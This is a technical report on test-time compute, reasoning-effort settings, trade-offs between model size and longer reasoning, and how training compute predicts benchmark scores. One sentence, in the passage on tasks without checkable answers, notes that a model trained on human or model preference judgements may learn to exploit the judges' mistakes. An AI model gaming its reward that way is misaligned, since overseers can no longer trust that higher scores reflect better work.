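The reward depends only on the final answer, so the developer doesn't have to specify how to reason. Attempts in which the model happens to check its work or abandon a bad approach are more likely to reach the right answer, so training makes those habits more common. The answers also get longer, because checking takes tokens. DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that it trained from a base model using only reinforcement learning. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

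If all 16 attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 5% chance per attempt gets at least one right answer in 16 about 56% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, that falls to 1.6%. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, explains in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that this is why developers usually begin by training on worked examples. The same problem helps explain why DeepSeek's early trials of reinforcement learning on small models achieved so little.

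A single reward for a whole attempt is a bigger problem on long agent tasks, where the model may take hundreds of actions. Dubois calls this a major hurdle.

Training can also make reasoning shorter. Dubois compares an expert, who knows which approach is likely to work, with a student who has to investigate ten. A model can learn to choose better approaches at the start and to recognise a bad one sooner, so it reaches any given level of accuracy with fewer tokens. The number of tokens a model writes is therefore a poor guide to how well it reasons, unless the comparison is between answers from the same model.

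### Repeated sampling, o1 and o3

In July 2024 Brown, Juravsky and colleagues published *Large Language Monkeys*, a study of repeated sampling. They tested an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Automated tests determined which attempts had worked.

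Without such a checker, additional attempts helped little in their mathematics tests. Llama 3 8B found a correct answer to 82.9% of a set of competition problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4% within 10,000. But when the researchers used votes and reward models to select the right answers, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, plotted accuracy on AIME against the compute used in reinforcement learning and, separately, the compute used to answer. Both plots were close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor added about the same number of points each time. The compute axes had no figures, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much compute an extra point required.

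On AIME 2024, GPT-4o solved 12% of problems and o1 solved 74% in a single attempt. That gap includes the effect of o1's extra training. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Neither method changed o1's parameters, although the scoring model added parameters and training of its own.

In December 2024 OpenAI tested an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, lists the cost of the smaller run as $200 per puzzle. At the same price for compute, the larger run would have cost about $34,000 per puzzle.

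The o3 that OpenAI eventually sold scored 60.8% at 50 cents per puzzle. It was a different model from the one tested in December, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from test-time compute. Still, the headline score from December was a poor guide to the product later sold under the same name.

### One model at several effort settings

Developers have since made test-time compute an ordinary setting. According to AI Central's *The Thinking Dial*, Anthropic combined quick answers and extended reasoning in one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. By that December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 offered five levels of reasoning.

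The table shows GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at five settings. Artificial Analysis measured the scores, tokens and times on the current version of its index. The last two columns come from the September version, which used a partly different set of tests.

| Effort | Score, current | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task | Score, September | Cost per task, September |
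| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 46 | $0.82 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 50 | $1.54 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 51 | $1.72 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 53 | $2.31 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 53 | $3.26 |

The September figures come from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a copy of the benchmark page by the software company Tabbit, which says it could not recheck them. The copy's costs for low and max do match those in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). On the current version, a task costs $1.42 at low and $6.24 at max.

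OpenAI hasn't published Astra's parameter count or training compute, but neither changes with the effort setting. The same model scores 43 at low effort, just below the median of 44 for models in its price range, and 57 at max, which puts it among the leaders. That 14-point difference is larger than the gap between Astra at max and the highest-scoring model on the index in November, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). On the September version of the index, Astra at low effort scored one point less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did at max.

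The same parameters can produce different scores depending on how long the model works on each answer. A single published score shows only one of these results, usually the highest. Which of two models scores better may also depend on how long they work.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, can rank above or below other models depending on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the model's results on the office projects of AA-Briefcase as Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Opus 5 scored 1223 at low effort, 1470 at medium, 1606 at high, 1693 at extra high and 1720 at max. It led every other model at max, but at low it was behind the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 1254 at its own highest setting. On the usual Elo scale, the difference between low and max means that Opus 5 at max would beat Opus 5 at low about 95% of the time.

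How much a model gains from working longer also depends on the test. Astra scored seven points higher at its max setting than at low on the September index, and scores 14 points higher on the current one. Opus 5 gained 114 Elo points on office projects from high to max. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both settings, and rose from 88.3% to 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

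### When more effort costs less

The effort setting isn't simply a measure of test-time compute. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores and total costs in two harnesses. A harness is the program that sends the model each new situation and carries out its moves. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

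| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, increasing reasoning effort from medium to max raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost by almost half. This is probably because a model that plans well needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request in which it has to read the situation again. More effort on a single question uses more tokens, but on a long task, extra work at one point can save a good deal of work later. Oddly, the model did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning as with a little.

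The harness affected scores more than the effort setting did. Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness at max effort. OpenAI had found a similar effect on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, because the standard one tests every company's model under the same conditions and the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

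### Where extra work stops helping

The gains shrink as effort rises. On the current index, Astra gained nine points from low to medium effort while its output grew by a factor of 1.8. From medium to max, its output tripled and its score rose by five points. The gain per doubling of output therefore fell from about 11 points to about three, so Astra's curve flattens even on a logarithmic scale, where o1's looked straight. ARC Prize notes in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases. Dubois says in The Transcript Desk's transcript that doubling the compute may bring only a small improvement. He seldom uses OpenAI's slower Pro version, though he knows many mathematicians who leave it running for an hour or two.

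Some of the flattening comes from the tests, because a model that already scores 97.5% has almost no room to improve. More effort can't help with a problem the model solves easily. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one mid-priced model 18 times on two small tasks, a program with eight planted faults and a set of ten mathematics problems. Every run got full marks, whether effort was low, medium or high. High effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the program and a third longer on the problems. As Saxton points out, the experiment is too small to show much about other tasks, but many everyday requests are probably easy in the same way.

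Extra reasoning can also make an answer worse. Saxton quotes a warning from Anthropic that a model whose reasoning effort is set too high may keep reasoning after it has run out of evidence, which "can degrade answer quality". Each step also adds another chance of error. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model never corrects, a 100-step solution is right only 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 61%. Long chains therefore help only if the model catches most of its mistakes, which is much of what reinforcement learning teaches.

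Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, but this is weak evidence that length causes errors, because hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes. A fair test has to give the same model the same problems at different effort settings. The Astra and Opus comparisons did this, and more effort usually helped.

The limits of working longer are hardest to assess on tasks that no program can mark. A vote can't choose among 50 business plans, because no two will be the same. Training for such tasks is also harder, and Dubois says that o1-preview, and even o3, learned mainly from problems with checkable answers. For other work, a developer can ask people or another model which of two answers is better and use those preferences as the reward. But these judges make mistakes, which the model being trained may learn to exploit.

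That limit is looser than it looked in 2024. On AA-Briefcase, where models produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations that have no single correct answer, Opus 5's rating rose at every step from low effort to max. But the last steps were expensive. Moving from high to extra high raised the rating by 87 points and the cost by 37%, and moving from extra high to max added 27 points for another 25%.

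## When longer reasoning can replace a larger model

A developer who wants better answers can train a larger model or let a smaller one work longer on each question. Both options use compute, but researchers have found no single rate at which one substitutes for the other. The rate depends on how difficult the questions are and how many the model will have to answer.

### A model 14 times as large

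In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, published a month before OpenAI announced o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of using extra compute. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. In the first method, a model fine-tuned for revision repeatedly revised its own answer. In the second, the model wrote many full or partial solutions, and a separately trained verifier scored the steps.

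The researchers sorted the problems into five difficulty levels, based on how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, and used the best method for each level. Revisions worked best on easy problems, since the first attempt was usually close. Harder problems needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Matching the method to the difficulty achieved the same accuracy as picking the best of many attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

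They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, the same amount of training data and a single attempt per problem. A model M times as large costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. If the small model may use the same total compute, its compute per answer can grow by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens the model would normally write over its lifetime, divided by the number it was trained on. The first term matches the cost of the large model's answers. The second is the compute saved in training, spread over all the answers. With M = 14, the small model gets about 258 times its normal compute per answer when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and only 16 times when R is 22.

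At low R, the small model with extra compute generally beat the large one on easy and medium problems. At high R, it did better only on the easy ones. On the hardest fifth of problems, no method helped much, and the larger model was a better use of compute.

Extra computation also sometimes made answers worse. The revision model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so a vote or the verifier had to choose among the versions. On easy problems, too much search turned up bad solutions that the verifier scored too highly. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models can also abandon correct answers when they reason longer.

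The comparison favored the small model. It didn't count the 2,048 attempts used to sort each problem, and the large model got no extra compute. The sorting also relied on known answers, although using the verifier's scores instead gave similar results in other tests. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, finds such problems throughout this literature. Studies often count a question as solved before the system has picked an answer, give the system information it wouldn't have in real use, or leave out some of the resources used.

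*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, given the right search method, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. But the best method depended heavily on the model, the problem and the reward model that guided the search. The 1 billion figure also excludes the reward model's parameters. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no method was best in every case.

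### One teacher with reasoning on or off

Since 2025, the usual way to make a small model reason has been to distil it from a large reasoning model. The student's answers then become much longer, which uses compute that could have gone into a larger student. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, answered every training question twice, with its reasoning mode on and then off. The researchers trained one set of students on the reasoning and the answers, and another on the direct answers alone. Because the teacher and questions were the same, any difference between students of equal size came from the reasoning.

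The students were Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, and the main training set had 1.3 million questions. The table gives average scores on two of the four groups of tests. Open-ended mathematics includes AIME and MATH-500.

| Student's parameters | Open-ended mathematics, direct | Open-ended mathematics, reasoning | General multiple choice, direct | General multiple choice, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
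| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student that reasoned before answering beat a 14-billion-parameter student that answered directly. On multiple-choice questions, reasoning made the smallest student worse. When the researchers trained students only on mathematics, reasoning also hurt the small ones in other fields. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 59.8 on general open-ended questions when it answered directly and 48.6 when it reasoned.

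Reasoning students took more compute to train than direct students of the same size, though, because the teacher's reasoning made the training examples 5 to 20 times as long. At equal *training* compute, a larger direct student was usually the better choice. In general multiple choice, a direct student with 7 billion parameters scored about the same as a reasoning student with 3 billion and took a fifth as much compute to train. In open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion direct student matched the 1.5-billion reasoning student, which took 1.6 times as much compute to train.

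The result is less clear for larger students. The paper says in one passage that no reasoning student matched a direct student of equal training compute, but in another that reasoning students with at least 7 billion parameters were among the most efficient on open-ended tasks. The data can't settle this because, based on the 1.6 figure, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning student should have taken nearly four times as much compute as the largest direct student. It could therefore be compared only with a curve fitted to the smaller direct students.

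These totals also leave out pretraining, because the students started from finished base models. That is reasonable for a company that downloads a base model, but a developer that pretrains its own would spend far more on the larger student than these totals show.

Whether reasoning was a good use of *test-time* compute depended mainly on the format of the question. On multiple-choice tests, reasoning made answers 10 to 15 times as long and was mostly a poor use of compute. On open-ended tests, it made answers about seven times as long, and the reasoning students were nearly as accurate as the direct ones for the same compute. From 7 billion parameters upwards, they were at least as accurate. At seven times the length, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning student that beat the 14-billion-parameter direct one in mathematics used about 1.5 times as much compute per answer.

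A developer can also combine training on direct answers with training on reasoning. Student models got most of the improvement when they trained on direct answers first and then on reasoning for the last quarter of their examples. When the researchers shuffled the two kinds of examples together and kept reasoning below half, the students improved in mathematics and still gave short answers.

In the same table, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 19 points higher in mathematics than the 3-billion-parameter one when both reasoned. Longer reasoning made up for smaller size only when the larger model answered directly, and as of 2026 the leading large models all reason at length.

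### How hard a problem a small model can handle

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four simple tasks that can be made arbitrarily long: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, telling whether a string has an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each model got 100 problems per task at each of 12 lengths, from 2 to 500 items, and could write up to 75,000 tokens.

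Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length. If we ignore the score a model could get by guessing, the chance of solving a problem with n items is about

p(n) = p₀ × e^(−n/ν),

where p₀ is close to 1 and ν is the length at which accuracy has fallen to about 37% of its starting level. For addition, ν rose from 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. It grew as the 0.69 power of the parameter count, so doubling the parameters multiplied the manageable length by about 1.6.

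Size helped most on addition. Under the better-fitting formula for each task, doubling the parameters at the recommended temperature multiplied ν by about 1.4 for finding an item, 1.2 for counting ones and 1.05 for matching brackets. The last two estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with no improvement.

The larger models' correct answers were not consistently shorter, so a small model that can solve a problem does so with much less compute than a larger one. We can use this to calculate how model size trades off against repeated attempts at addition. Suppose a perfect checker lets each model try until it succeeds, p₀ is 1, attempts are independent, and all attempts are equally long. The average number of attempts is then e^(n/ν), and the average compute is proportional to that number times the parameter count.

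| Numbers to add | Attempts, 1.5 billion parameters | Attempts, 70 billion parameters | Small model's compute relative to the large one's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 44 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 1,950 | 1.7 | 24 |

The small model is eight times cheaper for 50 numbers but 24 times more expensive for 200. Extra attempts can make up for a model's smaller size up to a certain difficulty, beyond which the cost rises sharply. The exact figures are only a rough guide, because the tasks are artificial and the largest model comes from a different family (Llama) than the other four (Qwen).

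*When2Think* (2026) found that reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters used more tokens than ones with 7 billion. This may be consistent with the finding by Laber and colleagues, who measured only correct answers. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, and small models give more wrong answers. Cutting off long answers saved compute but also lowered accuracy.

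### The cost of remembering a long answer

Counting FLOP understates the resources that long reasoning needs. For every new token, the chip has to read stored data about all the earlier ones, called the key-value cache, and this can take longer than the arithmetic. A small model's cache is large relative to the model. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, which takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs another 3.5 gigabytes of cache for a text of 32,000 tokens. The version with 32 billion parameters, over 50 times as large, needs only 8 gigabytes of cache for the same text.

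By FLOPs alone, a 14-billion-parameter model writing 8,000 tokens uses about as much compute as a 4-billion-parameter model writing 24,000. If memory reads are counted too, the smaller model can write only about 9,000 tokens with the same resources. Sadhukhan and colleagues concluded that a developer using Qwen3 should first move up to about 14 billion parameters and only then use more compute for longer reasoning or more attempts. For the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion.

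The threshold depends on hardware and software. The calculation assumes a data centre where each read of the parameters serves many users at once. On a personal computer with one user, reading the parameters can be the main bottleneck, which favours a small model. Small models also became more competitive when the researchers used sparse attention, which reads only the most relevant parts of the cache.

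*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that on certain hard tasks, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. Each token also takes more compute as the text gets longer, so doubling the input multiplies the compute by roughly four or more.

### Choosing size, data and attempts together

The comparisons so far take the models as given. A developer planning a new one can choose its size and training data with its later use in mind. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, extended the Chinchilla law in this way. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, total lifetime compute is

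6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use).

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" calculates the parameter count and number of training tokens that reach a given loss with the least total compute for training and inference. It finds that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more data than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. The study trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated the gains from training at higher ones.

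Heavy use favours a small model in Sardana and colleagues' analysis but a large one in Snell and colleagues', because the two differ in how much text the small model generates. In the first, its answers are no longer than the large model's, so it saves compute on every request. In the second, it generates so much more text that each answer takes more compute than the large model's, and with enough requests this uses up the compute saved in training.

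Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts, k, to the choice:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

The last term is the penalty for making a limited number of attempts. Training compute (6ND) and inference compute per token (2Nk) are each capped, so halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts it can make. The researchers fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Both this law and a second one, which directly predicts accuracy, favoured models that were much smaller and more overtrained than those Chinchilla's law would favour.

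They checked this with real models. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the best model trained at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter had 455 million parameters and succeeded on 27.3% of passages with two attempts at each. Under the same compute limits, a model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, could make 27 attempts and succeeded on 49.9%. Overtrained models like this one did better on all eight tests. They also stayed ahead after fine-tuning, although the best degree of overtraining was then somewhat lower.

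The main weakness is that a passage counted as solved if any attempt was right. As Emadi points out, the law doesn't include the work of finding the right answer among 27. The models are also tiny, and several scores were below 2%, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning models with billions of parameters.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a different joint law, which divides a training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, while the best amount of pretraining data stayed close to Chinchilla's rule. The budget excludes the compute used to run the model, so the law doesn't account for smaller models needing less of it.

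### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company has to choose between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. The large model answers each question directly in 500 tokens. The small one is just as accurate if it reasons for longer. By the 6ND rule, the small model takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train and the large one takes 8.4 × 10²³, so choosing the small one saves about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP in training. Each of the large model's answers takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP.

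If the small model's answers take more compute than that, the number of questions at which the totals are equal is

Q = 3(N_L × D_L − N_S × D_S) / (N_S × T_S − N_L × T_L),

where T is the number of tokens per answer, and L and S stand for the large and small models. Below Q, the small model costs less in total.

| Small model's tokens per answer | FLOP per answer | Small model costs less in total |
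| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 7 × 10¹³ | Always |
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Up to 10.8 billion questions |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | Up to 3.6 billion questions |
| 100,000 (five attempts of 20,000) | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | Up to 570 million questions |

At a billion questions, the small model uses less total compute than the large one if it needs 20,000 tokens per question, but not if it needs five attempts of that length. Choosing among the five attempts takes more compute. If a 7-billion-parameter verifier reads them all, the compute per question doubles and the break-even point falls to about 280 million questions, before counting the verifier's training. Emadi's version of lifetime cost includes such items, along with later updates to the system. Memory reads would lower the break-even point further because they add the most overhead to long answers.

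The answer also depends on who pays for training. If the company can download both models for free, choosing the small one saves nothing on training, and the small model is cheaper only when it needs fewer than 5,000 tokens. The same limit applies if the developer overtrains the small model on 20 trillion tokens, because training it then costs as much as training the large one.

If the large model also reasons, its answers cost more. At 2,000 tokens per answer, it uses as much compute as the small model does at 20,000, so the small model is cheaper for any number of questions. But reasoning would probably make the large model more accurate, so the company would have to test again whether the small one can match it.

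## What size and training compute still predict

Data up to early 2025 support the claim that the best model of a period is usually among those with the most training compute, though less firmly than the headline figures suggest. The same data contradict the much stronger claim that, of any two models, the one with more training compute is better. Parameter count predicts how many obscure facts a model knows, but not precisely enough to work out a closed model's size from the facts it knows.

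### 809 models in one regression

The largest test of what compute predicts comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, calculated each one's training compute as 6ND, and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After correcting the scores for guessing, they fitted

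ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + 0.789 × log₁₀C + period + developer + ε,

where y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789, enough to raise a score of 30% to 49%, or one of 80% to 90%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce". Whatever remains, ε, belongs to the individual model.

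Dividing any of these terms by 0.789 and raising 10 to that power gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The term for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score.

Mertens and colleagues divided up the variation in scores using a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explained 32% of the variation, developer and period together explained about 21%, and the remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share was 45%.

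### How 32% fits with 88%

The study gives much higher figures for the best models. Compute accounts for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period.

The 32% is a share of the differences among 809 models, whereas the 88% is a share of one model's score. The published coefficients reproduce both the 77% and the 88% if the calculation starts from a model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, for which the regression predicts a score of only 0.1%. The study puts GPT-4.5's compute at about four billion times that amount, so compute inevitably accounts for most of the increase in score. Similarly, age explains most of the height difference between a newborn and a basketball player, but little of the difference between two players.

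Comparing one leading model with a later one is more informative. MMLU-Pro scores rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The regression attributes +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress and +0.3 to the developer. The model-specific term contributes −1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than was usual for OpenAI, while Llama 2 70B used its compute more efficiently than was usual for Meta. By this estimate, the increase in compute alone was enough to produce the whole gain.

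That result depends on using one slope for all models. Among the major developers' 61 larger models, ten times the compute added only 0.467 to the log-odds, compared with 1.096 among their 61 smaller ones. With the lower slope, the extra compute would still be the largest single factor, but it would explain only about 1.7 of the 2.5.

### Choosing between two models

Compute is much less useful for ranking two particular models. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and period. Two models from the same company and period, with the same training compute, could therefore score 35% and 65%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the ratio was 186 to 1.

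The table shows the chance, calculated from these spreads, that the model with more compute scores higher. The calculation assumes that both models come from the same developer and period, and that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Ratio of training compute | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 63% | 59% |
| 3 | 70% | 65% |
| 10 | 87% | 79% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% |

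If one model was trained with twice as much compute as another, guessing that it is the more capable one is only slightly better than a coin toss. With a hundredfold difference, the guess is almost always right, but buyers rarely have to choose between two current models that far apart. The guess is less certain when the models come from different companies, because some developers use compute more efficiently than others. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft used it 60.5 times as efficiently.

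Some of this apparent efficiency comes from uncounted compute used to train teacher models, which Mertens and colleagues list among the possible sources of a company's advantage. In their example of progress in small models, the least training compute any major developer had used to score at least 15% in early 2023 was 10²³·¹ FLOP, for Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached that threshold with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a fiftyfold reduction. But Nvidia made Minitron by pruning a model with 15 billion parameters and then distilling from it. Training that larger model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Flan-UL2's total.

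The choice of models also affects how well compute predicts scores. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard of open models, on which 770 entries shared 211 base models. When a fine-tuned version had no token count, the researchers used the base model's. Two versions of one base model can therefore have the same compute but different scores, which lowers the share of the variation in scores that compute can explain. People choosing among open models face the same situation because many of the options are versions of the same few base models.

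### Weak points in the frontier result

The evidence on the best models relies on uncertain compute figures. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues had to use estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about 16 times the 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP you get by assuming that it used ten times GPT-4's compute. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would still explain most of the gain in log-odds, about 2.0 of 2.5.

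The researchers also repeated the analysis without those 16 models. DeepSeek V3 then became the last leading model, and compute still contributed the most, +1.5 of a gain of about 1.8. But the figure they used for DeepSeek V3, 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, matches 6ND with all 671 billion stored parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times Llama 2 70B's compute instead of 80 times. At the same slope, compute would then contribute only about +0.5. That number is only a rough check, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope, but it suggests that the repeated analysis supports the main result less than it seems to.

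The study also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because there was no data on the compute they used to answer. Including them hardly changed how much of the variation across all models each factor explained, since there were more than 800 models in total. But training compute then explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Nearly all the leading models since then have been reasoning models. Epoch AI found that reasoning models made a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. GPT-4.5, the last leading model in the data, was also one of the last that didn't reason at length, and GPT-5 soon overtook it.

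Large increases in compute probably produced much of the improvement up to March 2025 in frontier models that answer without long reasoning. The study can't establish that this is still true.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own composite benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimated that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's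 *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but warned that this figure was uncertain.

METR's finding is compatible with compute having grown at its usual rate while ability rose faster. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared to be a large advance, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that training it had taken around 10²⁷ FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that this would be roughly in line with the long-term trend.

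Even if growth in compute had produced all of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, and had then continued at the same rate with the same effect, it would account for only about half of the progress since (1 divided by 1.9). In that case, a formula that accurately predicted the ability of Anthropic's older models from their compute would underestimate its newer ones. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the effect of compute across their three periods, but their data ended before this acceleration began.

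The 1.9 figure warrants caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's broader estimate was about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR acknowledged that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The result also relies partly on models that nobody outside the company can test. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It notes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group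 says* reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the parts they can't see.

### A small model that matches large ones in mathematics

Parameter count has become an especially poor guide to a model's ability in mathematics and programming. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense model with 3 billion parameters from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. The researchers started from an open base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and trained it on solutions from much stronger teacher models. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems with checkable answers. Finally, they trained a single model on the best solutions from the different stages of that training.

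The table compares it with five other open models. OJBench consists of programming-contest problems and is harder than LiveCodeBench. The researchers took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, so test conditions may differ.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
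| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 93.2 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
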